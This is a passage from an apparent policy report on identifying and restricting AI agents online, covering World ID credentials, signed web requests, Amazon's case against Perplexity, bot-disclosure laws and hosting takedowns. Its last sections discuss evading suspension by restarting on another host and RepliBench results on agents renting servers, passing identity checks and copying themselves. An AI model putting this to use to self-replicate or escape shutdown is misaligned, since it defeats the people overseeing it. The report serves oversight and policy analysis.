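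Closer monitoring would catch more of this but reduce privacy. An agent with access to an inbox sends its provider other people's emails as well as its owner's. Those people never agreed to the provider's terms, and most of them won't know that an AI company's software is checking what they wrote for signs of abuse. A provider that keeps no records protects their privacy better but has much less evidence to examine when a platform complains.

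A mistaken ban can also do more damage than a mistaken block on one social network, because the customer loses the model everywhere, including for work unrelated to the complaint. If a small company serves 10,000 people through one account, they all lose the service too. Microsoft Research's test shows how an innocent customer might come under suspicion, because each of the six agents that leaked data and forwarded the message was itself a victim. A provider that saw only one agent's requests could easily have mistaken it for the attacker. Pausing the key and asking the owner what happened would stop the message just as quickly and let an innocent owner keep the account.

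## World ID and personhood credentials: proving that an account has one human behind it

Moltbook let 17,000 owners register 1.5 million agents, and X's liveness check also lets one person verify several accounts. Personhood credentials are meant to prove that each holder is a distinct person, without revealing who. A website could use them to limit each person to one account, or to three. With a limit of three, Moltbook's owners could have registered at most 51,000 agents.

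Cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues argued in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that AI had made them urgent. Their proposal relies on AI's inability to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. Three of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the largest such system, World ID. The paper endorses no particular system.

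### Enrolment, proof and revocation

An issuer, such as a government, a charity or a company, first checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. It can examine an identity document, measure a part of the body, or ask people already enrolled to vouch for the applicant. Vouching catches duplicates least reliably, because someone with two separate circles of friends might get a credential through each.

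In the design that Adler and colleagues sketch, the applicant has a pair of linked keys. The private key stays with the applicant, usually on a phone, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones. When the applicant signs up at a website, the phone proves that its private key matches a key on the list, without revealing which one. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true and discloses nothing else.

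That proof alone would let someone sign up a thousand times. The phone therefore also sends a code, called a nullifier:

code = f(user's secret, website, action)

The function f always gives the same code for the same inputs, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the secret. Suppose a forum receives the code 4821 when someone signs up. If the same person tries to open a second account, the phone produces 4821 again and the forum rejects it. A dating site would receive an unrelated code, such as 9037, so the two sites could not tell from the codes that they share a user. The issuer does not learn which sites the person has joined.

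The forum can also ban user 4821 for breaking its rules. The person can still use the credential elsewhere, but cannot return to the forum with it.

Lost and stolen credentials are harder to handle. The issuer needs to cancel them, but if it has kept no link between people and credentials, it can't tell which one to cancel. Backup codes can help, and short expiry dates limit the damage. Making replacement easy gives thieves less reason to steal a credential, but if a replacement produced new codes, a banned user could come back by reporting the old credential lost.

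### What the Orb records

To issue a World ID, the Orb, a sphere built by Tools for Humanity, photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that the person is unique (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). In *Prevent Double Human*, signumgc describes enrolment at a public event, where the Orb transferred the data to the visitor's phone and then deleted its own copy, and nobody asked for a name or an identity document.

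World has to keep a code derived from each person's scan so that it can recognise anyone who tries to enrol twice. It says it splits this code into encrypted fragments and stores them with separate organisations, so that no single organisation has the whole code.

According to World ID's *zero knowledge proofs*, when a person uses World ID, their phone proves that they are on the list of verified people and have not already done the same thing in the same context. World ID's technical documentation, *Crate world_id_primitives*, describes how the code is calculated from the user, the website and the action, as in the formula above. A site can therefore allow each person one account and, separately, one vote in each poll.

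World ID also offers a "session" proof, but according to the documentation, its code does not guarantee uniqueness. A developer who relied on that code could log users in but could not limit how many accounts each person opens. The documentation also states that one World ID account can register several device keys, which should let people replace a phone without changing their codes.

### Few people have enrolled

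In July 2026, Eightco (2026), an investor in World, reported that more than 39 million people had joined World's network and that an Orb had verified more than 18 million of them. The number verified is the relevant one here because the Orb establishes that a person is unique. That number had hardly changed since April, when World counted about 17.9 million, including roughly 1.1 million in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

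Eighteen million people is about one in 450 worldwide, so few websites could require a World ID without turning away nearly everyone. World released its app in more than 150 countries in October, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that users still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human.

The companies that have adopted World ID mostly offer it as an extra. Tinder gives verified users a badge and five free "Boosts", according to ForkLog. Docusign uses it to confirm that a living person is signing a document. Zoom's version became available to business customers in October. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes new tools for banks that combine a credential with a liveness check. World also has a "Concert Kit" for reserving tickets for verified people. This is closer to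 the original aim than Tinder's badge, because touts profit from posing as many buyers.

Some of this adoption is weak evidence of demand. Torpey points out that two of the first partners for the Zoom service, Pantera Capital and the crypto arm of Bain Capital, had bought World's cryptocurrency.

Low enrolment also means that the lack of a credential is almost no evidence that an account is an agent. Suppose a platform has 99 million human accounts and 1 million agents, and 0.3% of the humans and none of the agents have a credential. Among the accounts without one, 1.003% are agents, compared with 1% overall. If 90% of the humans had credentials, the share would be about 9%, which would justify a closer look at those accounts but not a ban.

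### Passports and identity cards

A credential issuer could check a government identity document instead of scanning the person's eye. Many websites already ask for a photo of a driving licence and a matching selfie, but this reveals who the user is. Adler and colleagues also warn that AI tools can fake both images, and criminals can buy photos of people holding up their passports.

The chip in a modern passport is more reliable because the government has signed its data. World's ProveKit toolkit uses that signature to prove facts about the holder, a spokesperson told The Block (2026). The calculation runs on the user's phone or browser, according to Unchained, and the website receives only the answer. In some other designs, a server does the calculation and sees the personal details.

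| | Orb scan | Photo of a document and a selfie | Proof from a passport chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user needs | A visit to an Orb | A document and a camera | A passport with a chip and a device that can read it |
| What the website receives | Proof that the user is a distinct person | Name, face and usually date of birth | Only the facts the user proves |
| What the limit counts | People | Documents, if the site keeps records | Documents, if the system adds a reuse code |
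| Main weakness | Special hardware and biometric data | Fake or purchased images | Many people have no such document |

Proving a fact such as age does not limit how many accounts a person can open. Someone could use one passport to prove that the holders of a thousand accounts are over 18, unless the system also adds a code that prevents reuse. An issuer can prevent reuse while preserving privacy by recording that a document number has been used, but not which credential it issued in return. Someone with two nationalities may still have two passports, so the issuer needs another way to catch duplicates.

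Governments can also issue credentials themselves. British Columbia already offers something similar, and Adler and colleagues suggest building on driving licences and passports because so many people have them.

### The cost of running 10,000 accounts

Operators can try to rent, buy or steal other people's credentials. The going rate for a World ID is not well documented, so the prices in this calculation are invented. If an operator needs N accounts on one platform, the platform allows k accounts per credential, and each credential costs p, then:

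cost = (N ÷ k) × p

For 10,000 accounts, after rounding up to whole credentials, that gives:

| Price per credential | 1 account each | 3 accounts each | 10 accounts each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 | $10,000 | $3,334 | $1,000 |
| $20 | $200,000 | $66,680 | $20,000 |
| $100 | $1,000,000 | $333,400 | $100,000 |

Paying people to pass X's liveness check would cost roughly $420 for 10,000 accounts, based on the earlier estimate of about four cents an account. If each account needed its own credential, the total would be 24 times as much even at $1 per credential.

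Limiting the number of accounts per credential is as important as the credential's price. If a platform accepted the same credential any number of times, one $20 purchase would cover all 10,000 accounts. In that case, Adler and colleagues expect the emergence of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts all day and hand them over to AI systems.

Bans raise the operator's costs further. Suppose the platform bans 10% of the operator's accounts each week. With one account per credential, the operator needs 1,000 new credentials a week, which would cost just over $1 million a year at $20 each. Replacing the same accounts by paying people to pass liveness checks would cost about $2,200 a year. Credentials therefore work best on platforms that are also good at finding abuse.

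Using each credential on several platforms lowers the cost per account. A $20 credential used at ten sites costs $2 per account, and a ban at one site does not affect the other nine, because the sites can't tell they are dealing with the same person. This protects ordinary users' privacy, but it also prevents sites from warning each other about a rented credential.

A $20 credential would make many kinds of spam unprofitable, since a spammer would lose money on an account that earns $5 before its ban. The price would be a smaller obstacle to a propaganda campaign with a government budget. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in account registration was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022. At $20 each, even the lower amount would pay for 240,000 credentials.

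Finding enough sellers might not be difficult. To obtain ten thousand credentials, a buyer would need only one in 1,800 of the people an Orb has verified to sell. World has given people cryptocurrency for enrolling, and someone who enrolled for the money may be more willing to rent out their credential.

Repeated checks can make a rented or stolen credential harder to use. Zoom's check compares the photo the Orb took at enrollment with a live selfie and the current video frame, so the person who enrolled has to be on the call unless someone fakes both the selfie and the video. Few people would accept such a check before every post on a social network.

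### The owner can let an agent type

As with X's liveness check, an operator with one agent can verify the account himself and then hand it over to the agent. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a site may struggle to detect a handover after sign-up. The site would have to look for signs such as activity at all hours, and would then be prone to the same errors as behavioural detection.

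They argue that the limit is still worthwhile because one deceptive account does much less harm than many. A romance scammer with one dating profile reaches fewer people than one with a hundred, and a false story spreads less easily without other accounts to amplify it. This argument is convincing for votes, reviews and reposts, where the deception depends on having many accounts. But the limit does little to help someone who is being bothered by a single persistent agent.

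The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes a trial version of AgentKit, which lets developers with a verified World ID attach proof of a human backer to their agents. A site could then treat all of one person's agents as a single customer. If one Moltbook owner's 88 agents all had the same backer, for example, the site could give them a single shared vote.

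Adler and colleagues would have a service temporarily bar people from vouching for any agent there if they fail to deal with harm caused by their agents. The service still wouldn't know the person's name, so a victim who wanted to sue would need another way to find out who was responsible.

They also expect honest operators to verify their agents voluntarily, which would make unverified agents look suspicious. That depends on verification becoming common.

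Okta and Vercel, which sell tools to software developers, are working with World on a narrower check, in which a person approves particular actions by an agent. This is stronger evidence of human involvement than a credential presented at sign-up, because the person has to respond before the agent takes those actions. Too many requests would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and people might start approving them without reading.

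### Biometric data and people who cannot enrol

People can't replace stolen iris data the way they can change a stolen password. Authorities in Brazil, Colombia, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Kenya, Portugal, Spain and South Korea have investigated World or restricted it. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in March 2024. In January 2025, Brazil's authority barred it from paying people for scans, on the grounds that payment could compromise their consent. Adler and colleagues noted in August 2024 that regulators elsewhere had lifted some restrictions.

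World defends the Orb by saying that it deletes its images and that websites never see biometric data. Outsiders have trouble verifying the deletion, because a device can contain a hidden way to extract data. World has published the Orb's designs, which helps experts inspect it but does not prove that a particular Orb follows those designs. Analysts quoted by Axios called the programme "problematic on many levels", citing security and governance.

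Checking identity documents avoids the eye scan but excludes people who don't have them. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Refugees may find documents especially hard to obtain or keep. Nearly everyone has an iris or fingerprint that a machine can measure, but people who live far from an Orb can't use World's system. Older people and anyone without a suitable phone may struggle with both document checks and eye scans.

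Adler and colleagues recommend accepting several issuers and using credentials for optional features instead of basic access. Both measures would exclude fewer people but weaken the limit on accounts per person. If a site accepts five issuers and allows three accounts per credential, someone who enrols with all five can open 15 accounts. If the credential is optional, an operator can use unverified accounts, although the site can give those less influence.

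### Anonymity and the power of issuers

A personhood credential reveals much less than an identity card, but it does not make anyone anonymous by itself. Websites can still recognise people through their browsers, email addresses or phone numbers. A dishonest site could also trick users into uploading a passport by claiming that they need to do so to renew the credential. People who don't understand the cryptography may assume that someone can trace their posts, and say less as a result.

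Readers could dismiss what people without a credential write. A hostile government could exploit this by denying credentials to dissidents. Having several issuers helps only if at least one is outside that government's reach.

A limit of one account per person also makes wrongful bans more serious. Someone whom a social network mistakes for an agent can now often open another account, but under this limit they may be shut out of the site permanently. In the earlier invented example, a liveness check locked out 19,800 humans. Under a strict credential system, each could return with the same credential only if the platform granted an appeal.

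The issuer itself could cheat by creating credentials for people who do not exist. Creating ten thousand of them would cost it almost nothing, and the privacy protections would make it hard for a website to tell them from real ones. Outside audits would help. Adler and colleagues also warn about issuers that have their own cryptocurrency, as World does, because the currency can complicate their financial relationship with users.

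### Reddit's checks on suspicious accounts

Reddit announced a lighter form of human verification in March 2026. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that, according to chief executive Steve Huffman, only accounts that seemed "fishy" would have to prove there was a person behind them. The signs include how quickly an account tries to post, and accounts that fail verification may be restricted. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) reports that Reddit was already removing an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, and that permitted bots would carry an "APP" label.

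Reddit planned to start with Face ID and passkeys (login keys that a person unlocks on a device) and was considering World ID for later. In an interview reported in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*, Huffman called Face ID and Touch ID the most lightweight option. These methods don't limit how many accounts a person can have, because one person can create passkeys for many accounts.

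Huffman said any outside verification service Reddit uses must not reveal users' real identities to Reddit, or their usernames and activity to anyone else, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. A personhood credential fits that condition well. Reddit does not prefer government document uploads, which fit it less well, but Slashdot notes that age-verification laws may require them in the UK, Australia and some US states.

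Reddit lets people use AI to write posts, though moderators of individual communities can forbid it. Reddit's check therefore concerns only who controls an account.

### Bots on the relaunched Digg

Digg, a site where users vote on links, had less time to find a solution. Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought it in 2025. The site charged for early access for several months before opening to everyone in January 2026, according to PC Gamer, and shut down two months later.

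Digg said in a statement, quoted by Messina on Product Hunt, that automated accounts had arrived within hours. It banned tens of thousands of them and used its own tools and outside services, but "none of it was enough". Reuters reported that the bots had undermined the voting system and that Digg had also failed to establish itself against larger social networks, so bots were only part of the reason for the closure.

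The earlier fee may have kept many bots out, though a small private site is also a less attractive target. A limit of one vote per person would have addressed Digg's voting problem more directly than detecting bots. But North America had only about 1.1 million World ID users, so requiring a World ID would have excluded most of the people Digg needed to attract. Digg could have let everyone read and comment while counting only verified votes, although at first a small and unusual group would have chosen what everyone else saw.

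## Signed web requests and disclosure laws: making agents identify themselves

A personhood credential gives a website evidence that a human stands behind an account, but a site that welcomes some agents needs to know which agent is visiting and who is responsible for it. For example, an online shop may want to let search engines read its pages but keep out a program that copies every price. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, lets an agent prove its identity by signing its requests. Signing is voluntary, so courts and legislatures have had to consider separately when an agent must identify itself.

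### Names that anyone can copy

Website owners have long used a text file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages they may read. The file doesn't stop a program whose author chose to ignore it. Its rules also identify programs by name, so an owner who allows one crawler and forbids another needs a way to check which one is visiting.

The usual clue to which program sent a web request is the User-Agent, a line of text giving the program's name and version. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that anyone can send another program's name. Even an honest agent may give a misleading name, because if it works through Chromium, the free software on which Google Chrome is based, it may have to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly.

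An IP address is harder to fake, but it often identifies a cloud company rather than the customer renting the machine. DseWiki's moderator faced this problem because nearly all the agents' edits came from Microsoft's cloud. An agent company can buy its own addresses, but Meunier and Major describe that as slow and expensive, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. The company could also agree on a password with each website, which might work for ten partners but not for an agent that visits millions of sites.

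### Signing each request

Like DKIM for email, Web Bot Auth uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking. In Meunier and Major's draft, the usual procedure is:

1. The company behind the agent publishes its public key in a small file at a standard location on its own domain, such as agent.example.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software adds a signature made with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting and the address where the key is published. It also has a creation time and an expiry time.
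3. The site fetches the key file and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key, so it doesn't have to fetch the file for every request.
4. If the signature is valid, the site applies its own rule to agent.example. It might allow everything, limit the agent to 100 pages an hour or refuse it.

The company and the site don't need to have dealt with each other before, and the site can still recognise the agent if its IP address changes. The site can also match a verified domain to a name in its robots.txt file, so an impostor can't claim a well-known crawler's permissions.

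Sometimes the site can't complete the check, perhaps because the server with the key file is down. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as "unverified" and weigh it with their other evidence. If sites treated the request as a forgery, one broken server could make all of a company's agents look like impostors.

If a signature covers only the site's name, anyone who obtains a copy could reuse it on any page of that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. According to the blog guide *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare, which sells protection against unwanted bots, recommends about one minute. Theft of the private key is more serious because the thief can make new signatures. The company can remove the key from its file, but a site that keeps a copy of the file for a day may accept the thief's requests until that copy expires.

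### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key for agent.example signed the request. It does not show who that is, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission to do what it is attempting. A company whose agents get a bad reputation can also switch to a new domain. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since they designed the system for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. Sites could start unknown agents on a low limit, as Gmail does with new email domains.

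The signature normally identifies a company or product, not the person using it. If a thousand customers use the same shopping agent and one of them abuses a site, the site may have to restrict all thousand. Separate keys for each customer would avoid this, but Meunier and Major warn against them because websites could use them to track individuals across the web.

Signing could be particularly useful when a well-known company loses track of its own agents. If OpenAI had signed every request leaving its test network, DseWiki's moderator could have known on 2 June whom to contact, provided the old wiki logged the signatures.

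A site can learn almost nothing from a missing signature, because people's browsers don't sign requests either. Suppose a site receives a million requests, half of them automated, and 90% of the automated ones are signed. Of the 550,000 unsigned requests, 500,000 would come from people, so a site that refused them all would block ten requests from people for every automated one. An email provider can require all senders to authenticate, since a mail server can authenticate a person's messages as easily as a program's, but a website has no equivalent rule that it could apply to everyone.

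An agent that works inside a person's own browser is especially hard to recognise because it can use that person's login and home internet connection. Its requests may look the same as the person's unless its developer chooses to mark them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a working group to write the signing standard, but the group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, explicitly excludes techniques for telling unsigned bots from people.

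### An unfinished standard with large backers

The IETF approved the working group in October 2025 and planned to have the main specifications ready for final review by April 2026, but the group missed that date. On 1 September 2026, the group published Meunier and Major's text as a working draft, which can still change and will lapse in March 2027 unless the group renews or replaces it.

Some of the delay may come from disagreement about what the standard is for. At a meeting in Montreal in November 2025, three participants objected to the existing drafts and asked the group to define the problem first, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. One of them, Brian Campbell, thought it would cost less to have the two computers identify themselves when they connect. Another participant, Jonathan Hoyland, warned that anyone could publish someone else's public key at their own address. The September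 draft deals with this by making sites check the key and the address together.

The proposal has powerful supporters. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. OpenAI, the BBC and the web-hosting company Vercel joined them in presenting possible uses at a July 2025 meeting, according to the minutes, *webbotauth* (2025), but doing so did not commit them to signing their requests. Cloudflare already checks signatures for its customers, according to *web-bot-auth*. Engineers from Cloudflare and Amazon are also working on a companion format, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), in which an agent's developer can state its purpose and how many requests to expect. A site can check request numbers against its own records, but must take the stated purpose largely on trust.

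It is harder to establish how much traffic agents already sign. Meunier and Major say only that most web requests carry no signature.

### Archives, small developers and new gatekeepers

Signing requests is easy for a small developer. It takes a domain, a key file and some extra code, and no company has to approve the key. It gets harder when websites accept only agents they have heard of. Suppose an archive copies pages from a million sites and 1% of them require it to apply for permission. At ten minutes per application, that is 1,667 hours, or about 42 weeks of full-time work. A large search engine could handle this work more easily, and many sites would probably approve it without an application.

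Reliable names also make it easier for site owners to block agents for bad reasons. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) give the examples of a housing site that blocks a program checking for discrimination and a shop that blocks price comparison. Such a program can sometimes pass unnoticed among other visitors when signatures aren't in use, but once they are, it must either identify itself to the organisation it is investigating or be grouped with the unsigned traffic that sites trust least.

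One proposal would let agents prove membership of an approved group without giving a name. An agent's developer first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that the developer is a real company or charge it $100. The agent then uses a zero-knowledge proof, like the one in a personhood credential, to show a website that some anchor has endorsed it. In return, the agent receives a credential that allows a certain number of requests. If the limit were 1,000 a day, an operator making a million requests a day to one site would need 1,000 endorsements, which would cost $100,000 at $100 each.

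The site can enforce that limit, but it can't block a particular agent by name or review what that agent did last month. It would have to ask the anchor to deal with persistent abuse, and the anchor wouldn't be able to tell from the credential which of its members was responsible. The proposal is at an early stage, and Rescorla and Barnes say it has not yet had significant security analysis.

Both systems could give more power to the network companies that handle traffic for many websites. Meunier and Major let such a company check signatures on a site's behalf. This saves the owner work, but the company's default settings may then determine which agents get in. Cloudflare reportedly accepts only one of the signature methods the draft permits, so an agent could follow the standard and still fail Cloudflare's check. Anonymous credentials don't remove this problem. Rescorla and Barnes expect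 that agents would register with a large network company acting as its own anchor, but wouldn't bother to authenticate to a small site that tried the same.

An undated *DRAFT Charter* for the IETF working group stated that the design should not create new "choke points" around the identity of programs other than browsers. The approved charter is milder and commits the group to "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

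### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity's Comet browser has a built-in Assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Before its release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a User-Agent that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

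Amazon won a temporary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026. District Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of the store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended her order within days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

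Perplexity told the appeals court that the agent acted no differently from a person visiting the store in a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). Amazon called the tool "a textbook violation" of the law.

On 4 August, three appeals judges lifted the injunction. They held that Perplexity was unlikely to have broken either law, because it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an agent.

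Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" for powerful and possibly destructive agents, as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case returned to the lower court.

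The judges considered only who "accesses" a computer under these two laws. They did not establish a right for agents to go unannounced, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore forbid customers to use undeclared agents, but it would have to detect the agents to enforce the ban, and an innocent customer would lose their account if it made a mistake.

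The fact that Comet runs on the customer's own computer affected the outcome, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The operator of a fleet such as iLands', which runs on company servers and chooses its own targets, would have a weaker claim that its users are the ones visiting a site. Many agents fall between these two cases. Ropes & Gray note that even Comet's Assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much the software company does and to disagree about where its responsibility begins.

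The judges were right to be wary of using a criminal law here, since a customer who lets software fill a shopping basket is not much like a hacker. But Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing when software is placing an order, for example so that it can limit the software's speed or investigate a mistake. Perplexity had an obvious reason to withhold that information, because Amazon had already announced that it would use the information to block the Assistant. Operators who expect to be refused under Wikipedia's approval rule have the same incentive. Operators would have more reason to declare their agents if sites promised to restrict declared agents only for what they did.

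### What disclosure laws require

Web Bot Auth identifies an agent to a website's computers, while disclosure laws mostly protect the people an agent talks to. An agent that only clicks through a shop's pages may therefore have nobody to inform. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2018, and several others have followed:

| Law | In force | Who must disclose what | Who enforces it |
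|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (SB 1001) | July 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot to deceive people in order to sell something or win votes must reveal that it is a bot | State attorney general |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | May 2024, narrowed in 2025 | Businesses must say that a customer is dealing with AI if the customer clearly asks | State consumer protection division |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | Businesses must disclose a chatbot that a reasonable consumer could mistake for a person | State attorney general |
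| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | August 2026 | Companies must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Mainly national authorities |

California's bot disclosure law is much narrower than its reputation. According to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), it applies only when an operator intends to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message and to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. The law therefore might not cover an operator who hides that an account is automated but describes the product truthfully. It also might not cover one who writes a good share of the posts by hand, because it defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the activity is automated.

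The law also applies only on platforms with at least 10 million monthly users in the United States, according to *California Bot Disclosure Law (SB 1001)*. That excludes every Mastodon server, including those that hosted the pro-Russian propaganda accounts. The law would not have covered TomWikiAssist's articles either, since they sold nothing and concerned no election. It could cover an iLands agent that advertises on X, but the agent would comply by stating clearly that it is a bot. Sampson and Van Eecke report in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that lawyers have generally read the law as also covering customer service bots, a less obvious case.

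People deceived by a bot can't sue under California's bot law, though Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes that they may try to use the state's unfair competition law instead. There is no well-known case of California enforcing the bot law, which took effect more than seven years ago.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have strengthened the state's existing disclosure law by requiring bots to disclose themselves more generally, with civil penalties of $1,000 per violation, as summarised in AGORA's *California AB 410*. If each account counted as one violation, an operator with 10,000 undisclosed accounts would owe $10 million. A committee held the bill back in August 2025.

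California's newer AI Transparency Act mainly requires large AI companies to mark generated images, video and audio, which an agent does not produce when it writes emails or forum posts. Ungovr puts the act under bot and agent disclosure in its list of AI laws, and reports that it took effect on 2 August 2026.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Its basic duty, to make sure people are told they are dealing with AI, falls on the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. Open-source developers are not exempt. Companies must also put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate, including text. The whole article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's amendment of July 2026 kept that date for the first duty but gave systems already on the market until December to add the marks.

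Under a third part of the article, those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Political news that an agent posts without human review would seem to need a label. A hobbyist's agent might be exempt, because the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

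Companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. By early December, regulators had been able to enforce it for only four months. They will also have to find out who runs an undeclared agent before they can fine anyone, and nobody managed to find out who ran the "Boom Protocol" accounts on Mastodon.

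## Cloud and hosting providers: identity checks, abuse detection and shutdown

An agent that never signs its requests or admits to being a program still has to run on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can shut the agent down. Many operators rent a server, because an agent on a laptop stops when the laptop is closed. The hosting company usually has the customer's name, payment details and login addresses, so it can often identify an operator who is anonymous to everyone else.

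### What a host knows about its customers

The server an agent needs depends on where its model runs. If a model provider runs the model, the agent needs only a small server, which costs about $5 a month. If the agent runs a capable open-weight model itself, it needs a powerful graphics processor (GPU). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* estimates that renting one suitable GPU costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $730 to $1,460 a month. One $20 job of the kind iLands' agents offered would pay for about four months of the small server, but only 10 to 20 hours of the GPU.

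An agent that runs a website or sends authenticated email may also need a domain name from a registrar, which can suspend the name without touching the server.

Hosts typically ask for an email address and a payment card at sign-up, and some also ask for a phone number or an identity document. A card is a fairly good check because a bank has already identified its holder, but criminals use stolen cards, and some hosts accept cryptocurrency. Many hosts limit how many servers a new customer can start and require a separate request for GPUs.

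After the identity checks, the host mostly watches how customers use their servers. A server that suddenly contacts thousands of unfamiliar machines or sends a burst of email will attract attention. The host can't tell from the traffic whether a model or an ordinary script is responsible, but it rarely needs to know, since its terms forbid the conduct either way. Because the host looks for unusual activity, an agent that sends little mail will probably go unnoticed until somebody complains.

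### From complaint to suspension

A takedown usually goes like this:

1. The person affected saves the evidence, including the IP address the agent used and the exact time.
2. They look up the address in a public registry, which names the company responsible for it and gives a contact for reporting abuse.
3. That company matches the address and time to a customer. If the customer is a reseller, the company forwards the complaint, and the reseller has to repeat the search.
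4. The host asks the customer for an explanation or, if the harm is serious, suspends the server at once.
5. The customer fixes the problem, appeals or leaves.

Some of these measures are compulsory. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content electronically and to tell customers why their service has been restricted. Since April 2024, ICANN, which coordinates domain names, has required registrars to act on well-evidenced reports of phishing, malware and similar abuse. That duty does not extend to ordinary unsolicited sales email, so it would not cover a fleet like iLands'.

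A complaint to Microsoft might have helped at DseWiki, because Microsoft could look up which customer was using its cloud addresses. The moderator could have reported the addresses without knowing that the customer was OpenAI.

Suspension works less well against an operator who has kept a copy of the agent's files and can restart it on another host. If a host takes T hours to suspend the agent and the operator takes M hours to restart it elsewhere, then:

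share of time online = T ÷ (T + M)

| Time to suspension | Time to restart elsewhere | Share of time online |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 48 hours | 1 hour | 98% |
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 80% |
| 48 hours | 24 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 24 hours | 14% |

The times are invented, but this example shows why faster suspension achieves little unless something also slows the operator's return, such as an identity check at the next host. An operator could avoid even that delay by keeping a spare server running at a second company, which would cost about $5 more a month.

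### How agents fared at renting servers

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a test of the skills an agent would need to copy itself without help. It covered four stages: acquiring money and computing power, obtaining a model's files, installing them on another machine, and keeping the copy running. The institute scored the tasks separately and did not ask any model to complete the whole sequence.

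In a test designed by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, models could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries.

A model that succeeds on 7% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 52% of the time. The ten-attempt rate is a fair measure of an agent that can keep trying, but a host that permanently rejected applicants after one failed check would stop the same agent 93% of the time. It would also reject honest customers who submitted a poor photo of their passport.

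The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 groups. Success rates rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025, a level that two models reached. By then, the leading models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy and keeping it running. Signing up with a host was therefore no longer the main obstacle in these tests. However, the institute gives no separate score for identity checks and thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

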